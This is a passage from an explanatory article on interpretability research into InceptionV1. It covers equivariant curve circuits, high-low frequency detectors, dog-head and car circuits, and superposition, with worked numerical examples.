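If the two ends of the arch were missing, the output would be 42 instead of 58. Real detectors also respond less to incomplete curves, but they have many more inputs, including lines and early curves at intermediate angles.

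### What symmetry saves

An arch detector and a bowl detector need the same pattern of weights, turned by 180 degrees. In the article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues described this kind of repetition throughout InceptionV1. In mathematics, a function f is equivariant if

`f(g · x) = g · f(x)`

for every transformation g in some set. For the curve detectors, x is the image around one position, f(x) is the list of ten activities, and g is a rotation. If the ten orientations were evenly spaced, turning the image by 36 degrees would move every activity one place along the list. The real family only approximates this, because it has gaps.

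Rotation is the most common symmetry in the early layers, but the thread also found families that differ in size or hue. In the middle layers, pairs of left and right mirror images become more common and rotated copies less so. An invariant neuron, by contrast, responds in the same way whichever way its pattern is turned. Depending on where rotated families appear, Olah and colleagues distinguished three types of circuit:

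| Circuit type | Example |
|---|---|
| Invariant to equivariant | Detectors for colour and for black and white combine into a family with colour on one side and black and white on the other, at various angles |
| Equivariant to invariant | Curve detectors at all angles combine into a circle detector |
| Equivariant to equivariant | Early curve detectors combine into full curve detectors |

When only the inputs or only the outputs form a rotated family, the grid of weights rotates with the members of that family. The circle circuit recurs at different scales, with small curves in conv2d2 forming small circles in mixed3a and large curves in mixed3b forming large circles in mixed4a.

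When both the inputs and the outputs rotate, what matters is the angle between them. If T turns both neurons by the same amount, the weights satisfy

`W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))`

up to a rotation of the grid itself. Consider ten early and ten full curve detectors, all evenly spaced. They have 10 × 10 = 100 grids between them, or 2,500 weights. Since only the relative angle matters, ten grids are enough to derive the rest. An arch is also its own mirror image, so the grid for 36 degrees clockwise is a reflection of the one for 36 degrees anticlockwise. That leaves six grids with 150 numbers, about a seventeenth of the original.

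The Alignment Newsletter estimates a reduction of about 50 times for the curve circuit as a whole, which would turn 50,000 parameters into about 1,000 numbers to understand. This figure is rough because the circuit contains several families of different sizes, and the reduction differs between them.

The saving depends on the copies matching closely. A square grid of weights can be rotated exactly only by multiples of 90 degrees, so copies at other angles differ slightly. For their diagram of the curve circuit, Olah and colleagues picked four detectors with particularly clean weights, oriented at right angles to one another. They warned that a family may lack a member or that one neuron may have slightly different connections, which someone who studies only one copy would miss.

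### The hand-written network

If a few rules and a lot of symmetry describe the circuit, someone who knows them should be able to write it from scratch. Olah did this with a small Python program that filled in the weights of an artificial network. The network had about 50,000 parameters and hundreds of neurons in five layers, building up to curve detectors. He set the weights without looking at those of InceptionV1, so he called the work a "clean room reimplementation", a software term for rewriting a program without access to the original code. Cammarata extended the work for "Curve Circuits".

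A short program can set so many weights because of symmetry. It can define a pattern once, for example positive weights along the tangent, and repeat it for each orientation.

Cammarata, Olah and their co-authors showed the same drawn curves to the artificial and natural detectors. The artificial detectors approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations but, unlike them, were not robust to colours and textures. This fits Cammarata's finding that successive families of shape detectors in the trained network take in increasingly sophisticated texture and colour neurons. The program reproduced the circuit's geometry but left out much of what makes it work on photographs.

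The drawn curves therefore made for a fairly easy comparison, because they isolate shape, which is what the artificial network was built to handle. The comparison also can't establish whether InceptionV1's later layers could use the artificial detectors in place of the trained ones. Those layers receive curves mixed with fur, shadows and blurred backgrounds, and they have adapted to the exact strengths at which the trained neurons respond.

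### Does a working copy show how the original works?

The reconstruction shows that the proposed algorithm, which combines edges, lines and early curves along tangents, is enough to produce curve detectors with roughly the right tuning. This alone doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm, because two neural networks can produce the same output by different methods.

Curves are also a favourable case because, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concedes, it is easy to imagine how a network could build curve detectors from edge detectors. A programmer who had never seen InceptionV1 might write a similar network, and its success would be evidence of the programmer's skill. Olah, however, was the first in the group to work out how the curve neurons are built from lines and edges. He knew the general plan from studying the trained network, though he did not copy individual weights.

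The evidence that InceptionV1 follows this plan comes from its weights, which are positive along the curve and inhibitory for opposing orientations. The reconstruction tests whether the description is complete. People can easily believe they understand a diagram of weights, but the program would have failed if the explanation had omitted an essential step. It worked for drawn shapes and exposed a gap in the description for colour and texture.

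Neither source of evidence shows conclusively what the small weights do. *Zoom In* acknowledged that the curve circuit has many small weights whose role the group didn't understand. A stricter test would keep the trained weights that the explanation covers, remove or scramble the others, and check how much of each detector's response survives. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, proposes a test of this kind called causal scrubbing. The experimenter replaces activity inside the network with activity from other inputs, choosing replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. According to the list, extending the method to images would take significant conceptual effort.

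Olah and colleagues also tested their understanding with a prediction. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. If the families in InceptionV1 are natural, this equivariant network should learn similar features. In mixed3b it did learn counterparts of the detectors for curves, object boundaries, parting fur and sharp protruding curves. The design required the rotated copies, so the evidence is in which features the network learned to copy. Olah and colleagues considered this a non-trivial prediction. They had made no effort to tune the network, so its test accuracy was, in their word, "abysmal".

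### Finding the families automatically

Symmetry saves work only after someone has found the families of neurons, which the Circuits researchers did by looking through neurons one by one. Gorton automated this search in 2024 with her group crosscoders, whose features each have one block of numbers for every rotated or mirrored version of an image.

Rotating such a feature amounts to moving its blocks around, in the way that rotating an image moves activity from one curve detector to the next. To compare features i and j, Gorton tried all 32 transformations and kept the best match:

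`S_ij = max_g cos(f_i, g(f_j))`

Here `f_i` and `f_j` are the two features' lists of numbers, and their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction. Two curve features at different angles get a high score because some rotation aligns them, though they may look unrelated in an ordinary comparison.

A map based on these scores separated mixed3b's features into fairly distinct clusters. One cluster contained both divots and corners, ordered from rounded to angular. Gorton's similar map from an ordinary sparse autoencoder showed structure within families such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less clear. She judged the clusters by eye and gave no score for how well they matched the hand-made families. The method also works from activity, so it can suggest which neurons or features belong together, but someone still has to read the weights that connect them.

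*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for such families to form. Its theorem applies to networks whose overall output is equivariant and whose function determines their parameters in a suitable sense, a property called identifiability. For any such network, some choice of parameters gives the same function with every layer equivariant as well. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for a large class of networks, but it remains a conjecture for others.

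For InceptionV1, the theorem fits mirror images better than rotations. A good classifier should give a mirrored dog the same label, and an unchanged output is a special case of equivariance. But ImageNet photographs are mostly upright, so the task doesn't require the network to recognise a dog at every angle. The early layers still contain many families of neurons that detect the same feature at different angles. This may be because short edges and curves occur at all angles even in upright photographs, but the theorem concerns the whole network and does not directly cover that case.

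### When features share neurons

The curve circuit was readable largely because its main features corresponded to single neurons. Gorton later found additional curve detectors that exist only as combinations of neurons, which are harder to connect to other features. The weight between two features at a given offset is u · Wv, where v is the first feature's direction in one layer, u is the second feature's direction in the next layer, and W is the matrix of weights between the layers at that offset.

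Overlap between features distorts this number. Suppose W contains only one meaningful connection, of strength 5, from a feature v′ to u, and u, v and v′ all have length one. If v and v′ are at right angles, the weight from v to u is zero. But if they overlap slightly, with v · v′ = 0.2, the formula gives a weight of 5 × 0.2 = 1, even though W contains no meaningful connection from v to u. In a layer with thousands of overlapping features, these spurious weights could far outnumber the real connections.

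Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called these by-products interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They had come to see the weights as a central obstacle to describing how a circuit works in general, rather than on one particular input. Their group had turned to attribution graphs, which trace the causes of a model's behaviour on a single example, mainly to avoid interference weights. The description of the curve circuit was general, meant to hold for every image. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* returns to this ambition of reading a network like a computer program and again identifies superposition as the difficulty.

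Training a network differently might avoid part of the problem. Voss and colleagues suggested in 2021 that networks with few non-zero weights could be easier to read, because they would lack the long tail of small ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forcing most weights to be zero. After they removed the parts that a given task didn't need, the remaining circuits often contained neurons for natural concepts, with a few connections that were straightforward to interpret. But these models were sparse from the start, while InceptionV1's curve detectors still have all their small weights. Voss and colleagues had already cautioned that using sparse networks to draw conclusions about ordinary ones was speculative.

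## High-low frequency detectors, a feature the authors did not expect

Curve detectors are easy to guess from edge detectors, so they left open the worry that researchers using the Circuits approach can only understand features they already have in mind. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and their co-authors addressed this worry by describing a family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a that they would not have predicted. Each responds to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues had introduced the family in *Zoom In*, where they wrote that the neurons confused them at first but were "simple and elegant" in retrospect.

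Fine detail and smooth texture differ in spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness rises and falls across an image. For a pattern of regular stripes, the brightness at position x is

`I(x) = m + A cos(2πfx)`

where m is the average brightness, A is the contrast and f is the spatial frequency. If f is 0.1 cycles per pixel, the stripes repeat every ten pixels. Real textures are mixtures of many such waves. Fur and printed text contain a lot of high frequencies. An out-of-focus background contains mostly low ones, because blur removes the high frequencies.

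A sharply focused bird may be about as bright as the blurred hedge behind it. An edge detector that compares brightness would then respond weakly at the bird's outline, but a neuron that compares the spatial frequencies on either side could still detect it.

### Evidence for what the neurons do

The feature visualizations of these neurons all show a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. For 3a:136, every image kept this contrast in frequency even when the researchers also optimized for variety. Other patterns appeared along the boundary, but the researchers thought these probably lay outside the area that really affects the neuron.

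The photographs that excited 3a:136 most were more varied. Many showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, a hummingbird's head feathers or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others had no blurred background, such as those showing the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The authors distinguished these neurons from boundary detectors because a change in frequency was enough to excite them even where no object ended.

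They then drew test images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that a neuron's preferred angle did not depend on one choice of pattern. Each neuron clearly preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered the full circle. Orientations span 360 degrees rather than 180 because half a turn swaps the fine and coarse sides.

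This evidence is thinner than that for the curve detector 3b:379. Cammarata labelled photographs from that neuron's whole range of activity, while the photographs for 3a:136 were only those that excited it most. In later work, Gorton sampled photographs at ten levels of activity because the strongest examples alone can make a feature look cleaner than it is. The high-low frequency detectors could therefore have a weak second function that went unnoticed. The case for them depends more on their weights.

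### Two textures and where they count

The network could have produced the detectors' orientation in at least two ways. The circuit might be equivariant-to-equivariant, like the one for curves, with cruder detectors for the same transitions already present in the previous layer, conv2d2. Or it might be invariant-to-equivariant, in which case conv2d2 would only measure how fine a texture is, and the orientation would come from where each measurement excites or inhibits the detector.

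Schubert, Voss and their co-authors looked at the weights into 3a:110 and found that most of the conv2d2 neurons fell into two groups. One group excited 3a:110 from the left and inhibited it from the right, and the other did the opposite. The remaining detectors had the same arrangement at other angles. The researchers were surprised to find that the same neurons made up the two groups for every detector. One group seemed to respond to generally high-frequency textures and the other to generally low-frequency ones, as the invariant-to-equivariant account predicts.

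To check that the groups were real, the researchers used a one-sided non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates a large table of numbers with a few patterns and requires some of the numbers in those patterns to be positive or zero. If `w_ij(d)` is the expanded weight from conv2d2 neuron i to detector j at offset d, the factorization is

`w_ij(d) ≈ Σ_k c_ik · s_kj(d),  with c_ik ≥ 0`

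and k takes only two values here. The channel factor `c_ik` gives neuron i's share in group k. The spatial factor `s_kj(d)` gives the effect of group k on detector j at offset d, and it can be positive or negative. The researchers showed the result for six detectors. With 192 input neurons and a 3 by 3 grid, these have 10,368 expanded weights, which the factorization replaces with 384 channel numbers and 108 spatial ones.

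The authors named the two groups the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. They repeated the factorization one layer further back, on conv2d1. The five main neurons in each factor had these channel weights:

| Factor | In conv2d2 | In conv2d1 |
|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
| Low frequency | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

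The weights decline gradually, so neither factor depends on a single neuron. Halving all of a factor's channel weights and doubling its spatial weights leaves the product unchanged, so weights can be compared only within a factor. The smaller numbers for low frequency therefore don't mean that factor is less important.

A factor is a direction, so the researchers could test it in the same ways as a neuron. Feature visualization produced a generic fine texture for the HF-factor and a generic smooth texture for the LF-factor. To find out whether the factors respond to frequency in general or only to those textures, they drew images with one frequency each and rotated them. Rotating the images changed either factor's response only slightly. Averaged over all angles, the HF-factor's response was strongest at high frequencies and the LF-factor's at low ones.

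The HF-factor also responded slightly to bright green and magenta. The authors suggested this as a reason why the fine side of the detectors' feature visualizations contains only those colours.

The spatial factors are close to mirror images in sign. Wherever the HF-factor excites a detector, the LF-factor inhibits it by about the same amount. If `s(d)` is the spatial pattern for high frequency and `−s(d)` the one for low frequency, the detector's output becomes

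`a = max(0, b + Σ_d s(d) · (h(d) − l(d)))`

where h(d) and l(d) are the strengths of the two factors at offset d. The detector measures how much finer than smooth the texture is at each position, and subtracts one side from the other.

The near-mirror symmetry also makes it less significant that there are two factors. If channel weights could be negative, a single factor, "high minus low", would reproduce almost the same weights. The most informative finding is that each neuron keeps its sign from one detector to the next.

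In the columns of the weight grids, Schubert, Voss and their co-authors noticed a 1-2-1 pattern, which reminded them of the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges. An example with invented numbers can use that filter as the spatial pattern:

```
 1   0  -1
 2   0  -2
 1   0  -1
```

Let fine texture have h = 3 and l = 0, smooth texture have h = 0 and l = 2, and a blank area have h = 0 and l = 0. The constant b is −4.

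| Left side | Right side | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Smooth | 12 + 8 = 20 | 16 |
| Fine | Blank | 12 | 8 |
| Fine | Fine | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | Fine | −8 − 12 = −20 | 0 |

The detector does not respond to a uniform texture, however fine, or to a boundary between high and low frequencies that is oriented the wrong way. It responds to fine texture beside a blank area, though less strongly. That would be consistent with the watermark and MP3 player screen examples, where the smooth side may have had little texture of any frequency.

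### What the factorization leaves out

Expanded weights ignore the ReLU in the bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a. The factorization on conv2d1 also ignores the ReLU of conv2d2. Schubert, Voss and their co-authors called this kind of linear shortcut "not a great approximation of the model's behavior". They kept it because it gives a reasonable idea of how an earlier neuron would influence a later one if the neurons in between were active.

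The shortcut would not work directly on pixels. In a plain weighted sum over a patch of fine stripes, the light and dark parts cancel, so the result is almost the same as for a grey area. The network can measure the amount of texture because the early ReLUs set negative responses to zero before later layers add the responses together.

Another problem is that the bottleneck's structure closely resembles that of the factorization. The authors acknowledged that this may partly explain why the two factors are so clear in InceptionV1. But they recovered similar factors in networks without this bottleneck, so the bottleneck alone is unlikely to have produced them.

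The neuron conv2d2:181 doesn't fit neatly, because it already responds to a contrast between textures and has a spatial structure of its own. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* mentions a handful of conv2d2 neurons that respond to different textures on different sides, so the layer contained possible precursors. If 3a:70 used conv2d2:181 as a precursor, the weights between them should form a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the two textures meet. Instead, they are positive on the fine side and negative on the other, like those of an ordinary member of the high-frequency group, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The authors guessed that conv2d2:181 responds more to high frequencies. They examined only this case and did not report how much of the detectors' input the two factors miss.

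### Finding where objects end

The next layer, mixed3b, uses the detectors mainly to find boundaries. Schubert, Voss and their co-authors ranked its neurons by the size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. The detectors also contribute to neurons for bumps, divots, lines and curves, to an hourglass detector (3b:365), and to 3b:276, which compares the texture at the centre of its receptive field with the texture around it.

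The authors called boundary detection "by far" the main use of high-low frequency detectors. The count alone supports this only modestly, because they did not say how common boundary detectors are in mixed3b as a whole. The arrangement of the weights is more convincing. The vertical boundary detector 3b:345 has a vertical line of positive weights from high-low frequency detectors that respond to a change across a vertical line. It also takes input from detectors for edges, colour contrasts and line endings, so a change in frequency is one of several signs that an object has ended.

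Most of these later neurons respond about equally whichever side is sharp. This symmetry suits a boundary detector, since the object in focus can be on either side, and it also explains why contributions to 3b:345 can cancel in its expanded weights.

Negative weights can be useful as well. The double boundary detector 3b:314 has positive weights where a boundary should be and negative weights where the object should continue without a break, so a change in frequency within the unbroken part reduces the detector's activation.

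In their survey of early vision, Olah and his co-authors called boundary detection the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors, meaning that training only produces features that help later layers. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not report switching the detectors off to see how much boundary detection worsened. They also listed four larger versions of the detectors in mixed4a.

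Schubert, Voss and their co-authors used four object boundary detectors as examples. Gorton's autoencoder later split one of them, neuron 3b:376, into two features, so the high-low frequency detectors may feed two features that share a neuron. Gorton did not report results for the high-low frequency detectors themselves.

### Similar neurons in other networks

This family of neurons would be of limited interest if it were a quirk of InceptionV1, so *High-Low Frequency Detectors* compares it with neurons in other classifiers. Depth here means a layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

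| Network | Layer | Depth | Single neurons shown | Factorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | Yes | Yes |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | Not given | No | Yes |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | Yes | No |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | Yes | Yes |

The authors factorized three other networks, and each had one clear high-frequency factor and one clear low-frequency factor, again with nearly opposite spatial patterns. So both the neurons and the circuit recur across networks. The authors also found some possible high-low frequency detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, and Olah and colleagues had earlier shown examples from VGG19.

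The similar depths are less impressive than they look. AlexNet has only eight layers, so the layer before or after would have changed its figure by more than ten percentage points. The comparison also relies on examples that the researchers selected by eye, without a measure of similarity or a count of the detectors in each network. (A later section takes up the wider question of whether networks learn the same features.)

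Entezari and Bair (2019) had already found such neurons in AlexNet while studying how the network responds to blur. Their preprint, *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, appeared on 26 December 2019, more than two months before "Zoom In". They rotated and blurred 51 simple shapes to make 2,534 images, and identified neurons that responded most at an intermediate level of blur.

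Only seven of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's second layer passed Entezari and Bair's strict test, and one of these responded to a boundary between a sharp texture and a blurred or blank area. Entezari and Bair realised that the test would miss most neurons of this type, because blurring the whole image makes one half of it better for the neuron and the other half worse. So they inspected the preferred photographs of all 256 neurons and judged that 36 responded mainly to such boundaries, and another 16 to a lesser extent. They called these neurons blur-contrast boundary units.

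The Circuits researchers found their examples in this same layer of AlexNet, so the two results support each other. Entezari and Bair used photographs and a method that traces a neuron's response back through the network's weights to the parts of the photograph responsible, instead of optimizing images as the Circuits researchers did. Their 36 units are a much larger share than the fifteen among mixed3a's 256 neurons, but the counts aren't directly comparable because Entezari and Bair's category was broad and included some units that also depended on colour or responded to blank areas. They left open which circuits produce this selectivity, and the factorization provides an answer.

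Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the InceptionV1 experiments since 2021, or a direct challenge to them.

### What the surprise establishes

The ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, says *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a "previously undocumented" family of detectors. The preprint on AlexNet makes that claim hard to defend. Entezari and Bair also connected their units to a long line of research on second-order boundaries, which are marked by a change in texture or contrast instead of brightness. In the 1990s, physiologists reported cells in cats that respond to these boundaries. A specialist in that field might well have expected a network trained on photographs to learn something similar, especially since the photographs in many ImageNet classes show a bird or an insect in focus against a blurred background.

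"Unanticipated" describes the Circuits researchers' own expectations, which they reported after finding the detectors. They hadn't written down a list of predicted features beforehand to compare with what they found. By the end of their article, they were wondering whether the detectors were so unnatural after all, since photographers have a word, bokeh, for the look of out-of-focus areas, and virtual reality uses blur as a cue for depth.

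The researchers' surprise is still some evidence against the common objection that people who interpret neurons by eye see what they are looking for, because they were not looking for a contrast in frequency. They arrived at the description by studying neurons that had puzzled them, then confirmed it with drawn images and weights. Olah and colleagues also hoped that interpretability could teach people useful new concepts, and offered this family of neurons as a small example. Some neuroscientists had told them that animals might have such cells too, and *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) has since described mouse neurons with a similar division.

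The survey of early vision has few comparable cases. The only finding in it that Olah and his co-authors explicitly called surprising was that families of neurons recur across models beyond the first layer. But some of the neurons they listed would have been hard to guess. Several in mixed3b respond to fur that parts like the hair on a head, which the authors thought might reflect the number of dogs in ImageNet. Others, which they named evolutes, respond to curves that face away from the middle.

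In other cases, the surprise was how the network used a neuron. Later layers often seem to use the triangle detectors in mixed3a just to detect several edges at once, or as one of many inputs for detecting boundaries that bulge outward, even though triangle detectors sound like something a programmer would put in a vision system.

Neuron 3b:372 shows how a fixed list of expected features can mislead. Net Dissect, an automated tool that matches neurons to labelled concepts, associated it most closely with cats. After looking at the neuron, the researchers thought it detected whiskers pointing left, a feature that was not on the list.

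These cases answer the strongest version of the worry, that the method can only confirm what people already believe, but they don't show how much it misses. High-low frequency detectors were hard to predict but are easy to describe in a sentence, and a feature without a short description might never have had its own article. The survey mentions many mixed3b neurons that its authors could not classify. Some seemed partway to detecting particular animal body parts but still responded to many other things.

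## Dog-head and car circuits, and neurons with several meanings

Researchers who doubted that networks contain meaningful neurons were more sceptical of detectors for faces and cars than of detectors for edges. In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues described two circuits involving object detectors in InceptionV1's middle layers. One recognises dog heads, and the other, which begins with a car detector, became their main example of superposition.

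### Two pathways for dog heads

ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. The dog-head circuit spans four layers. In three of them, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. The neurons in each pathway excite their counterparts in the next layer and inhibit those in the other pathway. Neurons at the end of the circuit are excited by both pathways, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases".

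A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at some position, and let inhibition be as strong as excitation:

`left = max(0, l − r),  right = max(0, r − l),  head = left + right = |l − r|`

A clear left-facing head with l = 10 and r = 0 gives 10. If l and r are both 10, the result is 0. This resembles XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Olah and colleagues said only that the real circuit has "some XOR like properties", so the cancellation in that circuit is presumably partial.

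The positions of the weights also fit this account. Some neurons detect a head together with a neck, and head detectors excite them only from the side where the head should be. Where the pathways merge, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, which lets the snout be at the same point in both cases.

The network could have used a cruder method, detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced separate pathways instead. They also noted that some parts of heads influence the final detectors directly rather than through either pathway.

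### How the evidence compares with that for curves

If each pathway handles animals facing one direction, damaging it should mainly affect the recognition of those animals. Olah reported such a test in his 2020 talk when discussing how the group knew it was not fooling itself. When the researchers removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network misclassified animals facing right.

"Zoom In" recommended this type of test. But Olah's slides give the result in one line, without the number of images, the error rate or the result for animals facing left. Without that last figure, readers can't rule out that the neuron is simply important for recognising animals in general. Still, the result suggests that the more direct routes could not fully make up for the missing detector.

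"Zoom In" listed seven kinds of argument for the curve detectors and held that they would work for other features too. For dog heads, the researchers had carried out much less of this programme:

| Evidence | Curve detectors | Dog heads |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Curves for all ten neurons | A head with impossible geometry but recognisable parts |
| Photographs | More than 800, labelled by hand, across one neuron's whole range | Examples without a labelled sample |
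| Artificial images | Drawn arcs at many angles and radii | One sentence on rendering heads from a 3D model |
| Weights | A full article tracing them to the first layer | A few paragraphs |
| Reconstruction by hand | About 50,000 parameters | None |

Olah and colleagues argued that using artificial images to study abstract features takes a lot of effort, while arguments from the weights remain easy to apply. But a weight can only be interpreted correctly if the researcher is right about what the neurons at both ends do. The dog-head circuit has more neurons to interpret than the simplest part of the curve circuit, and none of them has been studied as closely as 3b:379.

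"Zoom In" promised a later article that would analyse the dog-head circuit in depth and test the explanation by editing weights. That article never appeared in the thread. Distill's index ends with the articles on visualizing weights, branch specialization and weight banding, followed by a notice that more articles are to come. The group did publish the article it had promised on curves, *Curve Circuits*.

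The closest later result comes from Bozoukov, who trained sparse autoencoders on mixed4a to mixed4e. His autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the others to zero. He found features in mixed4b for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both feed one animal feature in mixed4c, which feeds three features in mixed4d, one for fluffy white dogs and two for dog legs.

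This is similar to a union of left and right, but only a partial replication. Bozoukov found the circuit while studying how features divide among a layer's branches, and did not report whether the left and right features inhibit each other or how removing them affects the network's answers. He also described the mixed4c feature inconsistently, once as a detector for animal faces and once for animals near the bottom of the image.

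### A car detector spread over dog neurons

The car circuit is just as tidy at first. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, many of them dog detectors, instead of using another dedicated car detector.

Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate" rather than the result of a network's difficulty in separating two things, such as cars and dogs. InceptionV1 had already separated them, with a pure car neuron in mixed4c, before it mixed the car signal with other signals. The researchers argued that sharing neurons frees other neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs do not occur together, a later layer can still distinguish them.

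The order of events in this circuit is good evidence that the network could tell cars from dogs. The benefit of mixing the two in one neuron is more speculative, because "Zoom In" does not trace how a later layer recovers the car signal or report a test of whether the network would do worse with a dedicated car neuron. A single circuit also provides little evidence about how often networks mix features this way.

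Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate patterns, so it is unlikely to be responding to some subtle visual property that all three share.

The neurons at the end of the dog-head circuit also respond to several kinds of image, but Olah and colleagues did not count them as polysemantic, because left-facing and right-facing heads are both dog heads. They called any neuron that responds to several cases "multifaceted", and called it "polysemantic" only if the cases are unrelated. This distinction depends on a person's judgement of which cases are related.

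Polysemantic neurons also make weights hard to interpret. Suppose neuron A has five meanings and neuron B, in the next layer, has five others. Each meaning of A could be connected to each meaning of B, which gives 25 possible connections, but the network has only one weight for all of them at a given offset. A large positive weight may be there because A responds to wheels and B to cars, but it also makes A's other four meanings excite B. A researcher cannot tell from the weight which of the 25 connections the network needs and which are side effects. A path through three such neurons has 125 combinations.

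Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one with pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. They had no method for doing either at the time.

### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows why sharing neurons can be worthwhile. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store whether an image contains a car, a dog or a candle. Give each feature a direction, so that the three directions form an equilateral triangle:

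```
car     ( 1.00,  0.00)
dog     (-0.50,  0.87)
candle  (-0.50, -0.87)
```

The neurons' activity is the sum of the directions of the features present, and for simplicity it can be negative here. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activity and that feature's direction, then applies a ReLU. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature interferes with the other two by lowering their readings.

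| Present | Activity | Car, dog, candle before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is present, the ReLU removes all the interference and the feature is recovered exactly. If two are present, each appears at half strength, and if three are present, none can be recovered.

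The alternative is to give cars and dogs one neuron each and ignore candles. That produces a squared error of 1 whenever there is a candle. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, the average squared errors are:

| p | Three features in a triangle | Candles ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.01 |

The triangle is better when p is below about 0.46, and much better for rare features, because two rare features seldom occur together. If they never do, the triangle produces no error. It needs the ReLU, because without it a lone car would also produce readings of −0.5 for dogs and candles. At p = 0.01 the average error would then be 0.015, which is worse than ignoring candles.

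### A formal account of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in small trained networks. Olah, who had been the lead author of "Zoom In", was one of the paper's authors. The main model compresses a list x of n features into m dimensions and tries to recover it:

`h = Wx,  x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)`

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features. The experimenters know exactly what the features are, whereas nobody knows this for InceptionV1.

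In one experiment, they used 20 features and five dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other arrangements. Without the final ReLU, the same network never stored more than five. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, they argued that the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle.

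They also tested features that never occur together, as "Zoom In" had supposed of cars and dogs. The networks tended to represent such features in ways that interfered with each other, while keeping features that usually occur together at right angles if there were enough dimensions. This supports the earlier explanation of why cars share neurons with dogs, though the evidence comes only from artificial data.

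So far the model explains why a network stores extra features, but not why some neurons have clear meanings. To study this, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. With common features, every neuron then represented a single feature. With rarer ones, some neurons became polysemantic while others in the same layer still represented one feature, and with very rare ones, almost all were polysemantic. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons calculated absolute values for up to 100 features, so networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

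These results match InceptionV1, whose layers contain both pure and polysemantic neurons, with a larger polysemantic share in deeper layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that the share rises because features in later layers are rarer, as floppy ears are less common than edges. The explanation is plausible, but researchers knew about the increase before they built the model, and the paper did not measure how rare InceptionV1's features are.

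Many of the artificial neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Their strongest responses came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker ones came from a mix of features. Something similar could account for part of the weak activity in the curve detector 3b:379 that Cammarata could not attribute to curves, though this has not been tested.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic experiments, so the findings about the artificial networks are solid. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of pure and polysemantic neurons to occur in real networks, but were much less sure about the geometric arrangements.

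They also reassessed the original thread, writing that its circuit analysis had been possible only because the weights connected neurons that were not polysemantic. "Zoom In" had treated features as usually corresponding to single neurons. The 2022 paper treated this as an exception that requires features to be common enough, or the network large enough, for neurons to specialise. One of its working definitions of a feature was something that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron.

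### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

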